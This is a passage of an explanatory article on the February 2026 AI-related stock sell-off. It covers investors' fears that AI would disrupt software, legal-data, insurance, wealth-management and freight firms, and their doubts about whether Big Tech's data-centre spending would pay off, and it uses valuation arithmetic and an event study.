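# The AI "doom loop" of February 2026: two opposed investor fears and one sell-off

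## What investors feared in February 2026

On Sunday 15 February 2026, Bloomberg News published an analysis of why technology shares, and by then many others, had been falling for two weeks. Investors were selling on two worries about artificial intelligence at once. The disruption fear is that AI will take customers, prices or profits from existing companies such as software makers and insurance brokers. The payback fear is that the hundreds of billions of dollars Big Tech is spending on AI infrastructure will not earn an adequate return soon enough. The pairing is odd because the first fear assumes that AI will work very well, while the second assumes that it will not pay off. Bloomberg quoted Julia Wang, an investment chief at Nomura, who called it a contradiction. The selling was also nicknamed the AI "doom loop", although strictly that term means a process in which each fall causes the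 next, which the two-week decline may not have been.

This account of Bloomberg's analysis relies on two summaries, PYMNTS's *AI Worries Erase $1 Trillion From Big Tech Firms* and EnterpriseAM's *Markets weigh AI's threat to incumbents against big tech's massive spend*. PYMNTS reported that both worries had been around for months but became prominent only in those two weeks, and that the selling took more than $1 trillion off the market value of the Big Tech companies investing most in AI. EnterpriseAM reported that Microsoft and Meta had each lost 16% since 28 January, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, was 11% below its recent peak.

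Reuters valued Microsoft at $3.2 trillion after it lost more than $350 billion on 29 January (*Microsoft plunges, Meta rallies as investors demand AI payoffs*, 2026). In *Big tech stocks lose billions as AI spending fears hit valuations*, Dogra and Murugaboopathy (2026) put its value on 13 February at about $2.98 trillion. Together these figures imply a fall of roughly 16% from its value before the 29 January loss.

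The 16% fall given for Meta looks wrong. *META Options History* (Options Analysis Suite, 2026) lists the stock at $672 on 28 January, $738 a day later, after good results, and $641 on 13 February. It had therefore fallen 5% from 28 January, or 13% from the day after. The figure may have been meant for Amazon, which lost 18% over the nine trading days to 13 February (Taipei Times, 2026). Meta's smaller fall matters because it was spending as freely as the others.

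The selling was news partly because it followed a long rise in technology shares. *From AI hype to AI fear* (heise online, 2026) described the rise from 2023 to 2025 as one of the strongest bull markets on record. Money poured into chips, data centres and software alike, and warnings of a bubble hardly slowed the rise. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote in a note to clients that, as late as October 2025, share prices made sense only if "almost every tech company would come out a winner" (quoted in Pringle, *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout*, 2026).

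### What a share price represents

A share's price is what buyers will pay today for a slice of all the cash the company may ever produce. Cash that arrives later is worth less now, so investors reduce its value using a discount rate, the yearly return they require. At a rate of 8%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 today. Most of a growing company's value lies in distant years, so its shares can drop by a third because investors have become less optimistic about the 2030s, even if nothing went wrong in the latest quarter. Software shares behaved this way in early February. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) pointed out that ServiceNow and Salesforce, two of the largest sellers of business software, had neither missed their earnings numbers nor told investors that they were losing customers to AI.

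Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. When a company "loses" $300 billion of it, buyers have lowered their estimate of what the shares are worth, but no money has left the company's bank account. The last few trades of the day set the price used to value every share.

Investors often compare companies by the price/earnings ratio, the share price divided by yearly earnings per share. A $100 share with $4 of earnings has a ratio of 25. If the price falls to $66 and earnings don't change, the ratio drops to 16.5, and the whole fall comes from lower expectations. A high ratio leaves more room for that kind of fall. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found in its March 2026 review that ratios for the broad US market were approaching those of the dotcom bubble, though Big Tech's ratios were lower.

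Shareholders worried about payback in February 2026 were watching free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Free cash flow is what remains for paying dividends, buying back shares or cutting debt. If a company's operations bring in $100 billion a year, capex of $40 billion leaves $60 billion, while capex of $100 billion leaves nothing. Its reported profit may barely change in the first year, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is used. A company can therefore report record profits while its free cash flow disappears.

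### The companies

The payback fear was about the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and rent out computing power or use it for their own services. Here the term mainly means Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, though the BIS also includes Oracle. The first four companies were planning more than $600 billion of capital expenditure in 2026.

Much of that money goes to chipmakers. Nvidia designs the best-known AI processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and Samsung makes memory. These suppliers get paid whether or not their customers earn the money back. Dogra and Murugaboopathy calculated that between the start of the year and 13 February, TSMC gained $294 billion in market value and Samsung gained $273 billion, while Nvidia lost $90 billion. Investors who doubted the returns on this spending evidently still expected it to continue.

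OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the AI laboratories that build the models, were not publicly traded in February 2026. An investor who thought Anthropic's products would take over an industry could not simply buy Anthropic shares, but could sell shares in the companies already in that industry.

Software firms were first among these. Most sell software as a service (SaaS), meaning that customers pay for a subscription, often priced per user. Salesforce, ServiceNow, HubSpot and Germany's SAP all work this way. Both fears applied to Microsoft, because it sells office software by subscription and is also one of the four big spenders.

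Investors also feared that AI would disrupt firms that sell expertise or information. These included Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database; Morningstar, which sells financial research; and India's Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, which do computing work for other companies. During the month, the fear spread to insurance brokers, wealth managers and logistics firms. These otherwise different businesses all charge for office work that a capable AI system might do more cheaply.

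### From late January to the end of February

Software shares fell almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the BIS. The concentrated selling began with the January earnings reports.

- 29 January: Microsoft fell 10% after reporting record AI spending and slower growth in its cloud business. The loss of $357 billion was the second largest for any company in one day, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). Meta, which had also raised its spending plans, gained 10%.
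- 3 February: Technology shares lost $300 billion in a single session, by the count of Fortune (2026), which traced the selling to executives at the data company Palantir, who had argued that AI could make much business software irrelevant. Ford and Reinicke put the week's rout down to a new legal tool from Anthropic.
- 4 February: The selling was by now international. The Star's *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) recorded falls of over 3% for SAP and almost 5% for the French advertising group Publicis. India's software exporters had their worst day in nearly six years.
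- 5 February: US software and data companies fell for a seventh straight session, as Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters.
- 6 February: Many shares rebounded, but Amazon dropped more than 5% on its spending forecast, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech Giant Amazon Leads $1 Trillion Market Wipeout*. Thomson Reuters ended the week down 20%, its steepest weekly fall ever, by the account of Advisor Perspectives (2026).
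- 9 February: The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, closed just below its record high, a recovery described by Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn't derail the AI bull*.
- 12 February: The index fell 1.6%, its second-worst day since Thanksgiving, as investors sold likely losers from AI, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again as Wall Street searches*.
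- 13 February: Amazon fell for a ninth day running, its longest losing streak since 2006.
- 23 February: IBM lost 13% on what Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* called "vague worries" about AI.
- 27 February: By the month's last trading day a run of viral blog posts had been feeding the mood with scenarios of millions of lost office jobs. The Star's *Time to deflate the artificial intelligence doom bubble* (2026) put the fall in US software services at 20% in under a month.

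The S&P 500 as a whole showed little of this. It fell 0.9% in February 2026, and seven of its eleven sectors rose, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026). Utilities gained 9.9%, while information technology lost 4%. The worst sector was consumer discretionary, down 5.4%, although only 19 of its 48 companies fell. Amazon, by far the sector's biggest member, probably accounts for most of that drop. Investors were moving money out of particular companies and into others, so the month was not a general crash.

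### Several different trillions

"$1 trillion" turned up in headlines all month, attached to different groups of companies and different dates.

| Companies counted | Period | Loss | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Tech firms investing most in AI | About two weeks to 13 February | Over $1 trillion | Bloomberg, as summarised by PYMNTS |
| Very large AI-related companies, led by Amazon | Week to 6 February | Over $1 trillion | FactSet data, in IBTimes UK |
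| S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 5 February | About $1 trillion | Singh and Ahmed |
| Software stocks in an iShares fund | Seven days to about 4 February | Almost $1 trillion | Ford and Reinicke |
| 164 software, financial and asset management stocks | Week to 6 February | $611 billion | Advisor Perspectives |
| US software companies | From their peak, within 12 months | About $2 trillion | JPMorgan, in Edwards |
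| Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and Alphabet | Start of 2026 to 13 February | About $1.39 trillion | Sum of figures in Dogra and Murugaboopathy |

Microsoft and Amazon account for most of the $1 trillion loss that Bloomberg's headline attributed to "Big Tech". Microsoft's market value fell by about $580 billion, from about $3.56 trillion before its January results to $2.98 trillion on 13 February. Amazon lost $463 billion over nine days of declines. Together they lost more than $1 trillion, without counting Alphabet or Meta.

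Microsoft is also in the S&P 500 software and services index, so its $357 billion loss on 29 January makes up more than a third of the trillion dollars that Singh and Ahmed reported for software. The same loss is part of the Big Tech decline, so adding the two totals would count it twice. Investors sold Microsoft that day mainly because its spending was rising while its cloud growth slowed, which is the payback fear. The software total therefore does not measure the disruption fear alone.

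The size of a reported loss also depends on the starting date. Amazon's loss was $463 billion over nine trading days but only $343 billion since the start of the year, because the shares had risen in January. JPMorgan's strategists measured the $2 trillion loss for software from the peak, a 34% decline that they called the largest 12-month fall outside a recession in over 30 years. Edwards quoted them correctly but wrote, one paragraph earlier, that the $2 trillion had vanished "last week".

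## How fear of AI disruption lowers a share price

Several times in February 2026, investors cut billions of dollars from the value of an industry within a day of a product announcement, often while its companies were reporting good results. When an AI company releases a tool that does part of the work an industry charges for, investors who had expected that industry to keep growing for decades become less sure that it will. They immediately lower the price they will pay for its shares, even though the next few earnings reports may look no different.

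### The arithmetic of distant cash

The Gordon growth model, a textbook formula, values a share whose cash grows at a steady rate forever:

P = C/(r − g)

P is today's price, r is the discount rate, C is the cash per share that the company will produce for its owners over the next year, and g is the rate at which that cash grows each year afterwards. The formula adds next year's cash divided by 1 + r, the following year's cash (1 + g times as large) divided by (1 + r)², and so on without end. The sum is finite only if g is smaller than r.

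A share with C = $5, r = 9% and g = 5% is worth $125, because the gap between r and g is 4 percentage points. If a new AI tool leads investors to cut their growth forecast to 3%, the gap widens to 6 points and the price falls by a third, to $83, even though next year's cash is still $5.

The fall is so large because most of the $125 comes from cash that arrives far in the future. Each year's cash contributes about 96% (1.05/1.09) as much to today's price as the previous year's. Over ten years that compounds to 0.69, so about 69% of the value comes from cash that arrives after year ten. Shares of slower-growing companies fall less. At g = 2% the same share would be worth $71, and cutting growth by two points would lower it to $56, a fall of 22%.

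Investors can also reach $83 without changing their growth forecast. They might require a return of 11% because the cash has become harder to predict, or decide the company has a one-in-three chance of ending up worthless. The price alone is not enough to determine which of these happened. In Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders favoured the first explanation, describing the erosion of a "visibility premium", the extra that investors had paid for software's dependable revenue.

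Software shares fell much as the formula would suggest. The Swiss bank UBS put the sector's price/earnings ratio, based on forecast earnings, at 35 in 2025 and 26 during the sell-off, the lowest since 2019, while analysts' earnings forecasts stayed stable. If a company pays out everything it earns, its ratio is 1/(r − g), so a ratio of 35 corresponds to a gap between r and g of 2.9 percentage points, and a ratio of 26 to a gap of 3.8. A surprisingly small change in expectations, about one percentage point less growth per year forever, would therefore explain the whole decline. This gives only a sense of scale, because no real company grows at one rate forever.

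Jason Ader, head of technology research at the investment bank William Blair (2026), described the same thing in terms of revenue. The average software company's valuation had fallen from about six times its yearly revenue to between three and four times. Meanwhile, the companies Ader followed had generally beaten forecasts that quarter and kept or raised their own guidance.

### What software companies could lose

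The most discussed threat was that customers would write their own software. Thomas Shipp of the brokerage LPL Financial, quoted by CNN (2026), asked why a company would pay for software if AI let its own developers build the equivalent in less time. Tools such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which can read and edit files, raised the same possibility for employees who do not program. Toby Ogg of JPMorgan, quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2026), listed in-house development and competition from new AI companies among the risks that kept investors from buying the fallen shares.

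A customer can also keep the software but pay for fewer people to use it. Under per-user pricing, a customer that needs fewer office workers needs fewer subscriptions. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 users who each pay $1,000 a year, giving it $100 million in revenue, and has costs of $70 million. If it keeps every customer but they cut their user numbers by 10%, revenue falls to $90 million. The vendor's costs barely change, because it still has to write and run the same product, so profit drops from $30 million to about $20 million. Ader thought that vendors who charge for usage were safer, and expected per-user pricing to give way to something closer to usage-based pricing.

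Cheaper programming also makes it easier for new competitors to enter. UBS expected a large number of new products to push down prices and margins, although it did not expect large companies to change vendors quickly because their existing systems are too complicated. Software margins were at their highest in at least 20 years, so they had plenty of room to fall. If the new products arrived in such numbers, UBS thought they could put at least half of all software firms at serious risk by early 2031.

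Insurance brokers, wealth managers, property agents and freight brokers mostly earn fees for advice or for matching buyers with sellers. Clients pay them because searching and comparing is slow, or because the broker knows things they don't. AI could let clients do more of this work themselves, or let rivals do it with fewer staff and charge less. Jade Rahmani of the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, quoted by Bisnow, wrote that investors were leaving "high-fee, labor-intensive business models". But these firms may not lose out, because they can use AI too, and their wage bills would fall before their fees did. Whether they keep the saving depends on how much competition forces them to cut fees.

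### From legal plug-ins to freight

Anthropic released 11 free, open-source plug-ins for Cowork on Friday 30 January. Each plug-in packages the instructions, data connections and steps for a particular job. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) listed versions for sales, finance, marketing and customer support, among others. The legal plug-in reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*.

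The big falls came on Tuesday 3 February. Thomson Reuters closed down 15.8%, its largest one-day fall on record, and an exchange-traded fund of software shares lost 5.7%, according to CNN. Reuters reported falls of 14% for RELX, the British owner of the legal database LexisNexis, about 13% for its Dutch competitor Wolters Kluwer, 10.5% for the financial data company FactSet and 19.7% for LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online.

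The plug-ins alone probably did not cause such a large fall in share prices. A full trading day had passed since their release, and Reuters described Tuesday's fall as a deepening of a sell-off already under way. Some of the other companies whose shares fell had news of their own, such as the advertising group Publicis, which dropped over 9% after publishing its results. Ford and Reinicke noted that Anthropic's launch announcement was four paragraphs long and that few people thought the legal tool was a game-changer yet. The tool mattered because Anthropic's coding tools had already changed how programmers work, and investors could imagine the same happening in many other office jobs. Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) reported that an updated Claude aimed at financial analysis set off more selling on 5 February, this time of financial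 services shares.

Insurance brokers fell next, on Monday 9 February. The S&P 500's insurance index dropped 3.9% while the wider market rose. Willis Towers Watson fell 12%, its biggest one-day fall since November 2008, Arthur J. Gallagher 9.9% and Aon 9.3%.

Accounts differ on which company's app was to blame. *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (Hughes, 2026) names Insurify, an online agent whose new app lets drivers compare car insurance inside ChatGPT. *The Latest AI Selloff* (Alpert) names Tuio, a Spanish insurer whose ChatGPT app gives quotes for home insurance. *Stock Shock* (Divine) and *The February 9 Fallacy* (Robinson, 2026) name both.

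The timing does not show which app triggered the sell-off. Ross (2026), writing for S&P Global, reported that Insurify announced its app before the market opened that Monday, but Insurance Journal's *AI Disruption* (2026) dated the news to 3 February. If the earlier date is right, investors ignored Insurify for most of a week and Tuio is the likelier trigger, even though its app was not available to Americans. Alpert wrote that Tuio's app would sell a policy within the chat, but according to Divine, neither app could do so.

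Both apps dealt with households, whereas the brokers that fell mostly serve companies. Gallagher later told investors that only $200 million of the premiums it handles were particularly open to AI competition. Tracy Dolin-Benguigui, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told Divine that this amounted to about 1% of Gallagher's revenue. Cindy Chen of the research firm CreditSights told Ross that investors were really selling because of what later AI systems might do to the brokers' core business, and that this worry was probably overdone too. But on 17 April, shares in all six brokers that Divine tracked were still below their 6 February prices, while the S&P 500 had gained 2.8%.

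On 10 February, Altruist, a private company that holds client assets for independent financial advisers, announced a tax-planning feature for its AI system, Hazel. The feature reads tax returns, pay stubs and account statements and drafts a tax plan within minutes. Shares in Charles Schwab fell 7.4%, LPL 8.3% and Raymond James 8.8%, according to *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*. ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026) called the day the worst since April for all three.

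Altruist built Hazel for advisers and left the formal tax advice to them. Users had already had the tax planning feature since 6 February, according to InvestmentNews' *Altruist expands Hazel AI with tax planning capabilities* (2026). Still, it was plausible that profits would fall. Neil Sipes of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors feared lower fees and a shift in market share. Altruist competes directly with Schwab for advisers' business and had signed up nearly 5,700 advisers.

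Shares in the property-services firms CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle fell 12% on 11 February, and those in Cushman & Wakefield fell 14%. The Edge Singapore attributed the falls to the newest AI tools in general. CBRE's results had been strong, according to CRE Daily's *AI Anxiety Shakes Brokers*. Rahmani thought the sell-off might overstate the immediate risk to complicated property deals, but a month later DW found that the firms' valuations were largely stagnant.

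One unlikely trigger was a white paper published on 12 February by Algorhythm, a former karaoke company worth $6 million, about SemiCab, its software for matching freight with trucks. An index of US trucking shares fell 6.6%, and the freight broker C.H. Robinson lost 15% after falling as much as 24%, according to Bloomberg's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* (2026). In Europe, Kuehne + Nagel fell 13% and DSV 11%, according to SupplyChainBrain's article of the same title.

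Algorhythm said SemiCab had cut the distance trucks drive empty by 70%. But the software was arranging only thousands of loads a month, in India, and had barely begun to find American customers, while C.H. Robinson handles more than 100,000 shipments a day. Dezember and Berger (2026) made that comparison in *Meet the Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks* and reported that Algorhythm's own shares ended the day up 30%, at $1.08. Choe reported that the advertising-software company AppLovin fell 19.7% the same day, despite beating profit forecasts.

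The size of these falls had little to do with the strength of the news. C.H. Robinson's shares fell about as much after a white paper from a $6 million company as Thomson Reuters's had after a leading AI laboratory announced a legal tool. Some of the selling was probably panic. Investors may also have already begun to doubt whole industries and sold at the first excuse, as the index company MSCI's finding of industry-wide repricing suggests. If so, the size of each fall reflected doubts that investors already held, and the announcement affected only its timing.

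### IBM and the COBOL post

IBM's share price fell 13.2% on Monday 23 February, its biggest one-day drop since October 2000 (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*). Anthropic had published a blog post that day about COBOL, a programming language that banks, insurers and governments still use on IBM mainframe computers. Few programmers now know COBOL, and companies that want to replace their COBOL systems pay consultants to spend years working out what the old code does.

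Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) explained how Claude Code, its programming tool, could take over much of that work. It reads all the code, maps how the parts depend on each other and describes processes that nobody remembers designing. It then translates the program one piece at a time, running the old and new versions side by side to check that they agree. The company's own engineers still decide what to move first and whether the tests are good enough. Anthropic said that a project could now take "quarters instead of years".

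Most of this was not new. Anthropic had presented Claude Code as a way of modernising old financial systems in a webinar the previous August, and IBM had long sold AI tools for the same job, as Fortune pointed out. IBM also objected that translating the code does not replace what its customers buy. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization* quotes a statement in which IBM said that moving code could not replicate decades of work on fitting hardware and software together. But IBM earns money from consulting as well as mainframes, and this argument applies less to the consulting. Shares in Accenture and Cognizant, which sell consulting but not mainframes, also fell, according to Tech Newsday's *IBM stock drops as Anthropic targets COBOL consulting with new AI tool* (2026).

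### Gong's event study

A one-day fall in a share price is weak evidence that news caused it, because the whole market may have moved. Economists use an event study to separate the effect of news from the market's movement. They estimate how the share normally moves with a benchmark, predict its return for the days around the event, and call the difference between the actual and predicted returns the "abnormal" return. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) applies this method to the COBOL episode.

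Gong sorted 31 companies into groups. Eight were legacy-service vendors, such as IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, which earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems. Sixteen were banks, insurers and payment companies that probably run on such systems. The remaining seven were software and infrastructure firms, including Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, and their average return served as the benchmark. For each company Gong calculated

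AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

where AR is the abnormal return on a given day, R is the actual return and Rₘ is the benchmark's return. The constants α and β describe the share's usual relationship to the benchmark, which Gong estimated over roughly 100 trading days ending about a month before the event. Adding up the daily abnormal returns gives the total effect.

From 23 to 25 February, abnormal returns averaged −6.4% for the vendors (standard error 1.4 points) and −2.6% for the financial companies (standard error 0.6 points). Gong centred the study on 24 February, but nearly all of the fall came on 23 February. Over 24 and 25 February alone, the vendors lost 0.9% and the financial companies gained 0.3%.

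The vendors' larger loss fits the disruption fear, because investors marked down the companies that sell the work AI might do. The financial companies also fell, which fits less well. They pay for that work, so cheaper modernisation ought to help them, and Gong had suggested beforehand that the two groups might move in opposite directions. Gong also scored each company by how often its official filings used terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe", and found no clear link between the score and the size of the fall. Being a vendor was associated with an extra loss of 2.6 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Investors seem to have sold companies by category, without looking closely at how much COBOL work each one did.

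Other news makes these figures harder to interpret. Anthropic's new security tool pushed down cybersecurity shares on 23 February, and Citrini Research's scenario of mass white-collar job losses was circulating at the same time. The group also has only eight vendors, so IBM's fall accounts for roughly a quarter of the average loss. Conventional standard errors treat companies as independent, but these companies' shares were all reacting to the same few days of news.

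The benchmark is a bigger problem because investors were also selling the companies in it over fears about AI. Gong's method understates the damage to the vendors if Salesforce and ServiceNow fell on the same news, and overstates the damage to the banks if those two stocks rebounded. Gong presents the exercise as an exploratory illustration, and it supports little more than that.

### How well protected the companies were

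Many analysts thought investors had underestimated how hard it is to replace established companies. For software, Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites a long-standing rule of thumb that running, fixing and updating a program accounts for 60–80% of its lifetime cost, and writing it for the other 20–40%. Even if AI made the writing free, a company that built its own software would save at most 40% of the total cost. It would also pay for all the upkeep itself, while a vendor spreads that cost over all its customers.

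Klotz weighs cost alongside six other factors: whether the software gives a company an edge over its competitors, how closely it must fit the company's own processes, the risk of depending on a vendor, speed, quality and legal compliance, and whether the company has the people to maintain it. Klotz expects companies to build simple utilities and programs that set them apart, and to keep buying the systems that regulators inspect or that the business cannot run without, such as core banking and accounting. A company that builds its own software also replaces its dependence on a vendor with dependence on an AI provider. Klotz concludes that the case against SaaS is "overstated" for most types of business software.

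Klotz's argument is conceptual and was not tested on actual purchases. The rule about upkeep comes from works published between 1980 and 2002, when people did all of it. Klotz notes that coding agents can already diagnose faults and write patches, and that some are starting to monitor software after release. Upkeep may therefore get cheaper along with writing the software, which would raise the 40% ceiling.

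The potential saving is small in any case. Richard de Chazal, Ader's colleague at William Blair, said that SaaS makes up about 5% of a typical company's technology costs, and technology 10–15% of its operating costs. SaaS is therefore less than 1% of operating costs, which gives a company little reason to risk breaking a system such as payroll. De Chazal added that a company that drops its vendor has nobody to blame when something goes wrong. Ader expected large companies to move slowly because they worry about data security and would need to retrain staff. He noted that cloud computing took almost ten years to become mainstream.

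Existing vendors also hold their customers' data and can use the same AI tools to add features faster. Nick Dempsey of Barclays, quoted by CNN, doubted that general AI models could replace industry-specific expertise. Clients' habits similarly help protect insurance brokers. Meyer Shields, an analyst at Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, told Divine that people had predicted the end of insurance brokers since the early internet, yet direct sales still made up less than 10% of American home insurance. US insurance rules, which vary by state, will also slow newcomers.

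Raphaël Vullierme, whose company WaniWani supplied the technology behind Tuio's app, accepted that complicated commercial insurance was safe in the short term. But he expected AI to be able to match its buyers and sellers within ten years, a prediction in which he has an obvious interest.

These defences protect a company's customer base more than its prices. A bank that would never replace its accounting system can still demand a discount when the contract comes up for renewal, or pay for fewer users. Most of the defences also concern only the next few years, which account for the smaller part of a share's value. If the company in the earlier example were so well protected that its cash kept growing by 5% a year for another decade before growth slowed to 3%, its shares would be worth about $96 today, which is more than $83 but still 23% below $125.

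## How Big Tech's spending plans lowered its own shares

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft's cloud division all stood to gain business from AI, so they had less to fear from disruption than insurance brokers or software vendors. Most of them lost value anyway because of their spending plans. Their results, published between 28 January and 5 February 2026, pointed to combined capital expenditure of about $650 billion for the year. Investors who had accepted rising budgets for years began to ask when the spending would produce a return.

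### Four plans and four reactions

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each gave a figure for the whole year. The Microsoft figure is an estimate from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tracks Big Tech's capital expenditure.

| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Growth in the last quarter of 2025 | Share price after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | Azure cloud services, 39% | Down 10% at the next close |
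| Meta | $115–135 billion | Total revenue, 24% | Up 10% at the next close |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | Google Cloud, 48% | Down 0.4% after hours, following larger swings |
| Amazon | About $200 billion | Amazon Web Services, 24% | Down 6% at the next close |

Microsoft lost the most market value. On its earnings call of 28 January, Microsoft (2026) reported quarterly capital expenditure of $37.5 billion and 39% growth at Azure, its cloud platform. Analysts had expected 39.4%, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft suffers sharpest one-day stock fall since 2020* (2026). Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley said on the call that the shares were already falling, even though earnings per share had risen 24%. Weiss thought investors were worried about the return on capital expenditure, because spending was growing faster than they had expected and Azure perhaps a little slower.

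Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, replied that Azure's growth was partly a matter of choice. Microsoft was short of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and had to divide them among Azure's customers, its own Copilot assistants and its researchers. Hood said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Investors who judged the spending by Azure's sales alone were missing some of what it bought. But the GPUs that went to Copilot also had to bring in enough revenue to justify their cost, and Microsoft had sold only 15 million Copilot subscriptions, equal to about 3% of its more than 450 million paying Office users at companies.

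Amazon had the largest plan, expecting to invest about $200 billion, up from $132 billion in 2025 (Amazon, 2026). Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had just grown at its fastest rate in 13 quarters. Amazon's shares still dropped about 10% in extended trading, according to China Daily (2026), and ended the next day down 6%, according to Barchart. Gil Luria of DA Davidson, quoted by China Daily, blamed "bigger increases to capex than to AWS revenue".

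AWS was also growing more slowly than its competitors. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, objected that AWS was a much larger business (Reuters, *Amazon shares slide as $200 billion outlay fans fears over AI returns*, 2026). The figures support him, since AWS added about $6.9 billion to its quarterly sales in a year, compared with about $5.7 billion for Google Cloud. Amazon also forecast operating income of $16.5–21.5 billion for the next quarter, below the $22.2 billion analysts had expected. Some of the pressure on that forecast came from satellites, quick deliveries and lower prices abroad, which have little to do with AI.

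On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said that capital expenditure would roughly double, from $91 billion to between $175 billion and $185 billion. The shares fell more than 6% after hours, rose more than 2% while the executives were speaking, and then slipped to a small loss (Fortune, 2026).

Meta's plan would nearly double its capital expenditure too, yet its shares jumped. LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* suggested that free cash flow was the main reason. Meta also expected its 2026 operating income to exceed the 2025 figure despite the extra spending, which gave shareholders some of the reassurance they wanted from the other companies. But the shares had lost the whole gain by 13 February.

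Growth explains these reactions better than the size of the plans does. Alphabet's increase of roughly $90 billion was bigger than Amazon's $68 billion, but Alphabet's shares moved much less that evening. Google Cloud was growing fastest, and Microsoft had narrowly missed a forecast. Four companies are too few to establish a rule, though, and every report contained other news.

### Where the cash went

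Amazon's free cash flow fell by more than two-thirds in 2025, from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion, while its net income rose 31%, to $77.7 billion. Its operations brought in $139.5 billion in cash, but it spent $131.8 billion on property and equipment and got back $3.5 billion from asset sales and incentives.

A budget of $200 billion would make Amazon's free cash flow negative unless its operations brought in far more cash. If operating cash flow grew by 20% again, to about $167 billion, free cash flow would be about minus $33 billion. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI also expected Amazon's free cash flow to be negative for the year, and they considered negative free cash flow across the hyperscalers as a group a "red flag" (Edwards, 2026, *Big Tech approaches 'red flag' moment*). Amazon reported that its free cash flow for the 12 months to March 2026 had fallen to $1.2 billion.

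Alphabet had more room to increase spending. Its operations generated $164.7 billion in cash in 2025, of which $73.3 billion remained after capital expenditure. Its operating cash flow needed to grow by 9% to cover a capital budget of $180 billion. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) said Alphabet's free cash flow might shrink to about $8 billion.

Microsoft paid shareholders $12.7 billion in dividends and share buybacks during the quarter, more than twice its free cash flow, the cash left after investing, of $5.9 billion. Free cash flow varies from quarter to quarter, partly because of finance leases, which are long rental agreements that accountants treat as purchases on credit. Microsoft counts these leases in its capital expenditure but pays for them over many years. That quarter it used fewer of them and paid for more of its equipment in cash, so free cash flow fell further than it otherwise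 would have.

The best-known estimate for the hyperscalers together, from UBS's *Downgrading US information technology*, put their capital expenditure at up to $700 billion in 2026. That would take almost 100% of their cash flow from operations, against a ten-year average of 40%. UBS lowered its rating on the US technology sector to neutral, in part because it expected this spending to grow more slowly. Its later article *Has AI capital spending become too much of a good thing?* (2026) gave the same percentages as shares of *free* cash flow, which must be a mistake.

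The companies had used much of the other 60% to buy back their own shares. Buybacks support a share price because they divide the same profits among fewer shares. Advisor Perspectives (2026) calculated that buybacks by the five largest companies peaked at $50 billion in the last quarter of 2021 and had fallen to $5 billion by the second quarter of 2026.

If a company spends $100 on a data centre whose future cash is worth $100 today, its shares should be worth the same as before. The price falls when investors doubt that the cash will arrive, or think it will arrive late. Hawtin, an investor quoted by Invezz (2026), wanted to pay less for uncertain future cash flow than for $60 billion of cash flow today.

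Delay alone can turn a fair investment into a bad one. At a discount rate of 9%, $300 billion that arrives in five years is worth $195 billion today, so a company that spends $200 billion to get it roughly breaks even. If the same $300 billion takes eight years, it is worth $151 billion today, and the company loses a quarter of what it spent.

Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the wealth manager Ameriprise, thought investors' patience had changed more than the companies had. Investors used to be comfortable with a payoff at some point in the future, Saglimbene said, according to EnterpriseAM, but "Now they want to know more immediately when the payback will come". In PYMNTS's fuller version, Saglimbene also called it a "no-win situation". heise online similarly observed that investors had taken rising capital expenditure as a good sign in 2024 and 2025 but now saw it as a threat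 to profit margins.

Doubts about one year's budget cannot explain all the selling, however. Microsoft lost $357 billion in market value in one day, more than twice its estimated capital expenditure for all of 2026. Even wasting that entire budget would not justify so large a fall, so shareholders must also have expected poor returns on later budgets or slower growth in the rest of the business.

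### How much revenue would pay for it

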